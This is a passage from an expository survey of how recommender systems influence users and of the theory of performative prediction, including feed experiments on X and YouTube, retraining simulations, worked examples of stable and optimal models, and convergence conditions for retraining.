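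Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who got a reminder because of the bonus, by dividing the difference in use by the difference in exposure. This gives a 93% increase in late-night use, which is hard to believe for a single clip of under 30 seconds. The figure is probably so high partly because it is relative to an average that includes people who sleep through the night. Everyone the bonus reached was using the app after 1 a.m. and presumably used it more at night than average.

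Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender system learned. Suppose the system underestimates how much a viewer likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows them, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. If updating its policy takes substantial resources or requires evidence above some threshold, the few responses it gets may never trigger an update. Luo and colleagues call this the inaction zone. The campaign forced a celebrity video into the feed, the viewer watched it, and the system corrected its estimate. In the A-or-B example, recommending B to a random group would have served the same purpose.

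The feeds did change, and the changes outlasted the campaign. These are some of the 38 categories that the researchers compared:

| Category | Share of the control group's feed | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
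| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most. Luo and colleagues think this happened because the system had updated its estimates of users' interests. The share of recommended videos that people played also rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If the reminders had only advertised celebrities, this rise should have been concentrated in related categories. Luo and colleagues think the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, though they can't rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the app in general.

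The evidence that the system corrected mistaken predictions about users is indirect, since the researchers could not observe those predictions. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the predictions about them would be least certain. The estimates fit this pattern. Celebrity content's share of the feed rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups just below the top fifth and by 0.6% or less in the others. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

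Another difficulty is that the campaign promoted celebrities, yet the table shows games gaining nearly seven times as much in relative terms in the following weeks. The time of day may be part of the reason. The platform's scores depend on when a person opens the app, and treated users were spending more time on it at night. If the system generally shows more games and anime at 3 a.m., these users' daily feeds would contain a larger share of both even if the system's estimates of their preferences had not changed.

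The experiment gives strong evidence that a tiny intervention raised use for weeks, and fairly good evidence that feeds changed too. It doesn't separate the effects of changed preferences from those of changed exposure, because the two groups continued to see different videos throughout the follow-up. A longer follow-up of the same kind wouldn't help. The platform could have kept the campaign week's data out of training for a random half of the treated users. If the extra viewing had lasted only in the other half, the system's learning would be the likely cause. To test for a preference shift, the platform could then have given everyone feeds from the same fixed model and compared what people chose.

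### Political opinions on X and YouTube

Surveys come closer than viewing time to measuring a change in the person. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction on which policy issues were most important, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

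Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they continued to follow them after it was off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this explains the result, because a chronological feed still contained those activists' posts. However, the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started with it on and those who started with it off had chosen their feeds before the experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

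Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had also found no political effects from switching the algorithm off. Given the results on X, they may have found none only because removing an algorithm doesn't undo the effects it has already had.

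Researchers detected a change in opinion over seven weeks, but that was too short a period to show whether the new opinions would last if people stopped following the new accounts. To find out, researchers would have to restore people's original lists of followed accounts and survey them again after several months.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Instead of changing the whole algorithm, the researchers used software to move posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.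 Finding out whether the change lasted would take a further survey some weeks after the feeds had returned to normal.

Experiments with YouTube videos had mostly null results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to resemble YouTube, using its real videos and recommendations. The researchers made the recommendations politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions about policy. The design suits the question well because the researchers controlled the recommendations while participants still chose what to watch.

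These null results are evidence against models in which recommendations change people quickly. In the worked example from Dean and Morgenstern's model, ten showings turned a sports fan into a cooking fan, but political opinions did not shift like that in these experiments. Slow drift is harder to rule out. In the click model of Jiang and colleagues, 20 showings would raise an interest of 1 by only about 0.1 and increase the chance of a click from 73% to 75%. An experiment lasting one sitting would probably miss a change that small, even though thousands of showings could add up to a large one. Testing for slow drift would take months of controlled recommendations, followed by a period in which all participants chose from the same videos.

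### Simulations of shops that retrain on their own sales

Researchers have used simulations to follow an entire market through many rounds of retraining, which no experiment described so far has done. They use real purchase records to decide when simulated customers shop and how much they buy. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulates two more years, retraining the recommender system every month. It repeats this with several systems and with adoption rates from 0 (customers ignore the recommendations) to 1 (customers always pick from the recommended list).

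They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to a few products. With full adoption, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly than with no adoption, and their average coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the system. For the market as a whole, most systems increased concentration, by up to 28%. The effect on similarity between customers depended on the system. LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular products at full adoption, increased the average overlap between two customers' purchases by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate system they tested, reduced it by 33%.

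The individual coefficient can overstate how diverse a customer's purchases are, because it covers only the products that the customer has bought at least once. Someone who buys only coffee and vitamins in equal amounts scores 0, the most diverse score possible, while someone who buys 30 kinds of product in unequal amounts looks less diverse. In this simulation, much of the apparent increase in diversity came from repeated purchases of already popular products.

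In the 2026 simulations introduced earlier, Barlacchi and colleagues also used music listening records and tracked the measures month by month. On the Amazon data, going from no adoption to full adoption of a system called SpectralCF raised the market's Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. For three of the eight systems, full adoption more than doubled the similarity between customers. In the music data, similarity rose by 15% at most and market concentration changed only mildly. The music catalogue was much larger relative to the number of users (9,254 artists for 366 listeners, against 1,448 products for 1,021 shoppers), which leaves more room for people to differ.

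The month-by-month results also complicate the 2025 finding about individuals. Higher adoption still meant more even consumption at any given time, but each person's consumption became less even as the months passed. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop. That is doubtful, because the decline occurred at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options from the user's own past favourites.

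These results come from simulations, so they cannot show that real shoppers' preferences change. The researchers chose the rule that links past purchases to later ones and left out price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. The simulations are more useful for comparing systems, since the same simulated customers became much more alike under some systems than under others. Experiments by Lee and Hosanagar on a real retail site, cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, provide some support. Recommendations there made each customer's purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. But customers may have bought different things only because they saw different things. A retailer could test this by removing the recommendations for a random group of regular users and recording whether their purchases returned to the earlier pattern over the next few months.

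## Performative prediction: stable models and optimal models

The simulated shops showed the results of retraining for particular recommender systems and assumptions about customers. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general theory that covers any model that affects its own training data, including models that forecast traffic, price loans or recommend videos. The theory doesn't depend on how the model affects the data.

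*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast must invalidate itself because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. Suppose that publishing a turnout forecast of ŷ leads to a turnout of 0.6 + 0.2ŷ. A forecast of 50% would produce a turnout of 70%, but a forecast of 75% would produce 75% and come true. A forecast that comes true always exists if turnout varies continuously with the forecast, because a continuous curve of outcomes between 0 and 1 must meet the line where outcome equals forecast.

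### Four definitions

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z, such as the squared difference between a predicted and an actual rating. Performative prediction replaces the fixed data source of ordinary machine learning with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that will arise if the model with parameters θ is deployed.

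The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

Here E means the average over the data given by the subscript. The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

θ<sub>PO</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

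A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that it produced itself:

θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

A model is optimal if it performs at least as well as every alternative when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce if deployed. It is stable if no alternative performs better on the data that the current model produced.

Retraining, or repeated risk minimization, fits each model to the data from the one before:

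θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged.

The A-or-B system described earlier has two stable models. If θ is the share of users it predicts will choose A, and it recommends A whenever θ is above one half, then retraining leaves θ unchanged at both 0.9 and 0.1. If every user prefers B, the stable models are 0.8, which comes from recommending A, and 0, which comes from recommending B. The model at 0 is also optimal because its predictions are never wrong, but retraining would never lead a system that started by recommending A to this model.

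### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same numbers can describe a video feed. Let X be 1 for viewers who cook and −1 for viewers who don't. The system predicts that a viewer will watch a cooking video with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the strength of the viewers' own leaning and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The influence might arise because the system displays the video more prominently to people it expects to watch it. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Without any influence, 70% of cooks and 30% of the others would watch.

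A model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone and has no influence, so ordinary learning from its data gives θ = 0.2. Once the system deploys that model, cooks watch 74% of the time instead of the predicted 70%, and the next round of training gives 0.24. With squared error as the loss, each round sets θ to μ + ε times its last value, so retraining produces

0, 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, …

and approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point the model predicts that 75% of cooks will watch, and 75% do.

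The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, but it doesn't have the lowest error. The performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted share of cooks who watch | Actual share | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
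| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model achieves lower risk than the stable model by exaggerating its predictions. Squared error is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, plus p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The second term reflects uncertainty about what an individual viewer will do. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The stable model has no gap, so its risk is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The optimal model has a gap of 6.7 percentage points, which adds 0.0044 to its risk. But its exaggerated predictions move the true probability up to 76.7% for cooks and down to 23.3% for other viewers, which makes both groups more predictable and reduces the risk by 0.0086.

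### Low error from learning and from steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering error learning and steering. If the current model is φ and the platform replaces it with θ, the new performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average error on the current data. A platform can lower this term by learning more about people as they are now. The term in brackets is the change in error that comes from the change in the data, and a platform lowers it by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

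In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one makes the learning term worse, because error on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Steering then lowers it by 0.0111. An engineer who compared the two models on logged data would reject the optimal one, and only deployment would show that its error was lower. (Whether a system might come to change people's preferences for its own benefit is a further question.)

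A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a system serves people well. The error formula doesn't account for whether the extra cooks enjoyed the video or whether the other viewers missed something they would have liked, so the risk is 0.1833 either way.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The prediction looks correct in the hospital's records, even if continued treatment would have saved the patient. To check for this, the hospital would need to know what happened to similar patients whose treatment continued. A model can also look inaccurate because it helped. In another of the paper's examples, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, and the patient gets extra care and doesn't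 return.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model under conditions on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** Changing the parameters by some amount changes the data by at most ε times that amount. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
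- **Smoothness, β.** Changing a data point by some amount changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, by at most β times that amount. The slope must also change at most this fast when the parameters change.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

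‖θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)<sup>k</sup> ‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two sets of parameters.

To see why, take two models that are a distance d apart and retrain each on the data it produces. By sensitivity, the two datasets differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets then differ by at most εβd at any given θ. At the bottom of one bowl the slope is zero, so at that same point the slope of the other bowl is at most εβd. But strong convexity makes a bowl's slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from its bottom. The two bottoms, which are the two retrained models, are therefore at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and they all end up at the same place. (The full proof also covers cases where the best model lies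 at the edge of the allowed range.)

In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.2. The distances from the stable model are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each a fifth of the one before.

For a system that predicts star ratings and learns from squared error, the condition is that raising the prediction by one star must raise the rating by less than one star. The average effect in the joke experiment of Adomavicius and colleagues was 0.35 stars, well below that limit.

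The theorem guarantees convergence when its condition holds, but retraining may still converge in a system that doesn't meet the condition. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 people to simulate a bank scoring loan applicants, who changed some of their financial details in response. In one version of retraining, the bank took a single small step towards a better fit each time instead of refitting the model completely. This version converged when applicants responded weakly, although none of the settings tested met the theorem's condition for that method.

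### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, they can construct a problem on which retraining never settles.

Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle. Let the loss be βyθ, with β > 0 and θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. Starting from θ = 0.01, the outcome is slightly positive and retraining jumps to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining jumps to 1, and it keeps alternating between the two, however small ε is. The model at θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Adding a large enough penalty on the square of θ makes the loss strongly convex and stops the jumping.

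**No smoothness.** In this example, the loss has a sharp kink whose position depends on the data, and the outcome is again εθ. If ε is 0.1, the best fit to the data produced by a model at 2 is −5, and the best fit to the data produced by a model at −5 is 2. The loss is strongly convex, but its slope changes so abruptly at the kink that a small change in the data moves the best fit a long way.

Retraining can fail when outcomes are too sensitive to the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts θ, the outcome y is 1 + εθ, and the loss is (y − θ)². Each round of retraining then replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε is 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches the stable model at 2. When ε is 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. When ε is 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but retraining from any other point moves away from it. When predictions influence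 outcomes this strongly, methods other than plain retraining are needed.

**Jumps in the data.** Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining from 0 then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and again no stable model exists. The A-or-B system also has a jump, at the point where it switches its recommendation, but it has two stable models. No finite ε describes a jump, so the theorem covers neither case.

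*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids all of these failures by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. If a learning method's long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, picking at random from the models it has deployed gives an approximately stable mixture, however the data changes in response. In the example with the jump, it is enough to train on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. The predictions are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, and so on, approaching one half, with outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1. The result is strong because it assumes almost nothing about people. But the mixture is only stable, and its error may be much higher than the optimal model's.

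Data that doesn't respond to the model also helps. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data stays the same whichever model is deployed, the factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. For example, if half the data is independent of the model, a factor of 1.5, which is too high for the original guarantee, falls to 0.75.

### A stable model can be the worst one available

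Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions every stable model lies within 2L<sub>z</sub>ε/γ of every optimal one, where L<sub>z</sub> is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a platform that retrains until its model stops changing can still end up with an error well above the lowest possible.

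In their example the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

One could read z as a viewer's political leaning, with negative numbers for one side and positive numbers for the other, and θ as the leaning that the model attributes to the viewer. The recommendations then move the viewer's leaning in the direction of the model's guess. Substituting εθ for z gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

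Let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. The factor εβ/γ is 0.75, so retraining converges. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75:

| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Performative risk | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |

The risks are negative because this loss leaves out a constant, but only their differences matter. Each new model fits the latest data better than the one it replaces, but each deployment raises the performative risk, and retraining ends at the model with the highest risk in the range. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.5 here, which rules out none of the available models because they are all within 1 of the stable one. In the coin example, where the stable model is nearly as good as the optimal one, the bound is 0.4 and the true distance is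 only 0.083.

"Worst" here refers only to prediction error. The two optimal models, at −1 and 1, assign the viewer the most extreme leaning allowed and push them towards it. The model at 0 assigns no leaning and doesn't push them either way, which many viewers would prefer. So the example is a strong objection to using retraining to minimise error, but it isn't evidence that retraining harms users.

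Miller and colleagues also found how weak the influence must be to rule out this trap. The performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge, and the data also meets a condition on how it changes between one model and another. Between the two limits, retraining reliably reaches a stable model, but that model can be the one with the highest performative risk.

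A platform would have trouble noticing that its stable model was a bad one, because to check whether a model is optimal, it has to know what data every other model would produce. Checking for stability only requires retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a range of models, estimating from the results how the data responds, and choosing the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. This works well if the response has a simple form, such as outcomes shifting in proportion to the parameters. But Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has recorded a distribution map in the real world. Researchers have mostly tested the theory on invented responses, sometimes added to real datasets, so nobody knows how often a platform's stable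 model is a bad one.

### How well the assumptions fit recommender systems

The theorem requires weak influence, but a recommender system's influence on clicks can be very strong. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how a search result's rank affects clicks. They used a browser extension that rearranged people's results at random, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the top result down changed the traffic it received by as much as 66%.

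Unlike that figure, ε measures how much the data changes for a given change in the parameters. If a model predicts that a viewer will watch one video for 20.01 seconds and another for 20.00, a tiny update can swap their order, and the viewer's chance of clicking on each may jump. The average change over millions of viewers may still be gradual, because few of them will have a near-tie at that moment. But some updates, such as a change to one clip's numbers in matrix factorization, affect many viewers at once. The assumption of weak, gradual influence is therefore plausible for predicted ratings, doubtful for ranked lists, and false for a system like the A-or-B one that gives everyone the same recommendation.

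Strong convexity is a worse fit because it implies a single best set of parameters. Matrix factorization has no such set, since doubling all the users' numbers and halving all the items' numbers leaves every score unchanged. Neural networks have the same problem in more complicated forms. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since viewers respond to what they see, not to the parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. Under some further conditions, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions, or close to one.

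However, their method of comparing datasets requires that anything that can happen under one model can also happen under every other. Recommender systems can violate this requirement because they control what people see. If one model shows a bicycle-repair video and another never does, people can watch it only under the first model. A feed could meet the requirement by giving every video a small chance of appearing, but this would produce some poor recommendations.

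Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times leads to the same data distribution. This is the hardest assumption to defend. A viewer who has already watched ten cooking clips may respond to the next one quite differently from a viewer who has watched none. The experiment on X gives direct evidence that a feed's effects can persist, because the accounts that people had followed under the algorithmic feed still shaped their chronological feed afterwards.

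Kehrenberg and colleagues partly justify the assumption by suggesting that D(θ) can stand for the data that arises once people have finished adapting to the model. Traffic might settle within hours of a change in a navigation app's recommendations, whereas loan applicants might take years to adjust their finances. On this reading, the theorem describes a platform that waits for people to adapt before it retrains. ByteDance's system updated its parameters within minutes, far too soon for anyone's tastes to settle, so the theory must be extended to cover influence that lasts from one model to the next.

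## Retraining when the model's influence is strong, lasting or hides outcomes

The proof that retraining converges applies to a model whose influence is weak, ends when the platform replaces the model, and leaves every outcome visible. A recommender system can break all three conditions. Its ranking may affect clicks more than the content does, its effects may outlast the model that caused them, and it gets no data on how people would have responded to videos it didn't show.

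### Strong influence and the stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can learn something real about people even when the model's own influence is much stronger. The main assumption is that part of each outcome stays the same whichever model the platform deploys. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In the case of watch time, it might be the quality of a video, while the model's influence comes from displaying videos with high predicted watch time more prominently. If the current model predicts f<sub>t</sub>(x) minutes for video x, people on average watch it for

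αf*(x) + βf<sub>t</sub>(x)

minutes. Here f* is the stable signal, α is its strength, and β is the feedback, meaning the minutes of viewing that each extra predicted minute adds. (In the convergence theorem, β stood for smoothness instead.)

The platform retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Such penalties are called regularization. For a video with average watch time m, the best prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for watch time gives

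f<sub>t+1</sub> = (αf* + βf<sub>t</sub>) / (1 + δ)

The model may change how often each video appears without affecting this result, as long as every video still reaches someone.

Predictions stop changing at αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round of retraining multiplies their distance from that point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any start if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Engineers normally use regularization to prevent overfitting on small datasets, but here it weakens the feedback. If β is 3, predictions grow without limit when there is no penalty (δ = 0), but a penalty of δ = 5 halves their distance from the point above every round.

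If β is the same for every video, the final predictions are the stable signal multiplied by a constant, so they rank the videos correctly even if the predicted minutes are wrong. Hardt gives the example of a click that is 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality, and argues that retraining will eventually settle on quality. But with β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

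Keeping old data can make retraining far slower at reducing a model's error. Hardt shows this for language models that train partly on text from earlier versions of themselves. Suppose humans write 10% of each new batch and the current model generates the rest. A model that trains only on the latest batch halves its initial error in 7 rounds. A model that trains on everything collected so far, starting from a pool the size of one batch, needs about 1,500 rounds.

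A platform that only needs a ranking can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This removes the growth but keeps the proportions between videos. Hardt proves that if β is positive and the same for every video, the rescaled predictions approach the proportions of the stable signal however large β is, unless they start exactly opposite to that signal.

### Two videos with different feedback

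Feedback probably differs between videos, since a place at the top of the page may do more for a video with a striking thumbnail than for one with a dull thumbnail. Hardt's update still works in this case, with a separate β for each video. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 2 minutes and feedback of 0.8, and video B has a stable signal of 3 minutes and feedback of 0.5. If the first model predicts zero for both, the predictions are:

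| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A, no penalty | 0 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 4.88 | 5.90 | 10 |
| Video B, no penalty | 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 6 |
| Video A, δ = 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Video B, δ = 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the system ranks B first for three rounds and then switches permanently to A. Its final predictions are accurate because people watch A for 10 minutes when the system promotes it that heavily, but 8 of those minutes come from the promotion.

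A penalty of δ = 1 restores the order, but people now watch A for 3.33 minutes and B for 4, both twice what the model predicts. An engineer who judged the model by its accuracy would therefore remove the penalty.

Any penalty δ above 0.4 is enough here, but videos of more similar quality need a larger penalty. If B's stable signal were 2.1 minutes instead of 3, δ would have to exceed 5.8. A platform that doesn't know the signals or the feedback can't tell how large a penalty it needs. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking by stable signal, but when feedback differs between videos, it does so only if the penalty is large enough.

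### How two retraining steps reveal the feedback

The platform can also work out β from its own predictions. Without a penalty, the predictions for video A in rounds 1 to 3 are 2, 3.6 and 4.88, so they change by 1.6 and then by 1.28. The stable signal adds the same amount every round, so it cancels out of the changes, and each change is β times the previous one. β is therefore 1.28/1.6 = 0.8. With a penalty, the platform multiplies this ratio by 1 + δ to get β. A's stable signal is then 3.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2. The same calculation for B gives 3, so the platform could rank B first without waiting for retraining to converge.

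In the A-or-B example, the system always makes the same recommendation, so its influence never varies and it couldn't separate that influence from users' preferences without recommending B to a random group. The calculation works for the two videos because each model makes a different prediction and watch time responds in proportion. A penalty wouldn't help the A-or-B system either. With δ above 1, its predicted share for A would always fall below one half, and it would end up recommending B even if every user preferred A. Ranked lists fall between the two cases, since a small change in a prediction may leave the order unchanged or may swap two videos.

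Measurement error is a bigger problem in practice. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that the strength of feedback is generally unknown in applications, and that retraining carries estimation errors into later data. Suppose the platform starts its calculation at round 9, when A's prediction is rising by only 0.27 minutes per round, and the round 10 prediction for A is 0.05 minutes (three seconds) too high. The ratio of the next two changes is then 0.64 instead of 0.8, and A's stable signal appears to be 3.4 minutes, wrongly putting it ahead of B. The calculation therefore works best early, when predictions are still changing quickly.

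Calculating β from two steps also requires the stable signal to stay constant. Suppose that interest in A's topic grows between rounds 2 and 3, and the signal rises from 2 to 2.5 minutes. The third prediction is then 5.38 instead of 4.88, the changes are 1.6 and 1.78, and the platform calculates a β of 1.11. It wrongly concludes that the feedback is too strong for retraining to converge and that A's stable signal is about 1.4 minutes, though the signal has risen. Hardt's formulas show that the changes in predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish drifting preferences from changing feedback. Retraining still converges if the drift dies out and the penalty keeps the feedback under control, but the platform can no longer calculate β from two steps.

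Retraining cannot recover a stable signal if none exists. With enough regularization, all predictions shrink to zero, and with rescaling, they keep their initial proportions. Whether people's tastes have a stable part is an empirical question. They have none in Dean and Morgenstern's model, but in Rossi and colleagues' model the stable part is the reader's initial opinion.

A stable signal also doesn't necessarily measure quality. If a misleading thumbnail attracts the same number of clicks from curious users under every model, those clicks are part of the stable signal, and the retrained model will learn to predict them.

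### Influence that outlasts the model

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the assumption that a model has the same effect whatever came before it. In their version, called stateful performative prediction, the data d<sub>t</sub> depends on the previous data as well as on the current model:

d<sub>t</sub> = Tr(d<sub>t−1</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>)

The rule Tr is called the transition map. In one example, a fixed share of the data reflects the current model and the rest repeats the previous round. In another, some groups hear about a new model later than others, so they are still reacting to an old one.

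Stability now involves the people as well as the model. A model and a data distribution form a stable pair if the distribution stays the same while the model is in place, and retraining on data from that distribution gives the same model.

Brown and colleagues use a simple example to show that memory makes retraining harder to stabilise. Each round, the outcome y becomes

1 + εy + εθ

where y on the right is the previous outcome and θ is the model's prediction. Retraining sets θ to the previous outcome, so y becomes 1 + 2εy. If ε is 0.4 and y starts at 1, the outcomes are 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on, approaching 5. If ε is 0.6, they are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and keep growing. Without memory, the outcome would be 1 + 0.6θ and retraining would settle at 2.5.

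In general, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β is the smoothness of the loss and γ is its convexity. The original theorem only required εβ/γ to be below 1. In this example β and γ are equal, so the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2.

The example also shows how a short experiment can underestimate a model's influence. With ε = 0.6, raising the prediction by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round. If the platform keeps the higher prediction in place, the increase grows to 0.96 in the second round and eventually to 1.5. A platform that stopped measuring after one round would think its influence was below the original limit of 1. Waiting for people to adapt before each retraining doesn't stop the predictions from growing indefinitely, because the model then trains on data that shows the full effect of 1.5.

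When influence is weaker, waiting between retrainings mainly saves computation. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants: one reacted to each new model immediately, one a round late and one two rounds late. Retraining every third round required fewer retrainings at the two weaker levels of influence tested, but retraining every round took less time at every level. Under both schedules, the quickest group did slightly better at first, receiving about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

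These results assume a fixed transition map, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether one exists, let alone how sensitive it is. People's behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the season or a change in the law. *Partially Performative Prediction* models this by drawing a share of the data from an outside source that varies over time. The stable model then moves too, and retraining follows it with a delay. The total extra error from this delay is at most a constant multiple of the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves.

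Outside influences can therefore help or hurt retraining. In a simulation based on records of 30,000 credit card customers, a larger outside share brought retraining closer to the stable model's performance when the outside source was fixed, but moved it further away when the source changed at random every round. A fixed source gives the model something constant to learn, much like Hardt's stable signal.

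### Stable sequences of models

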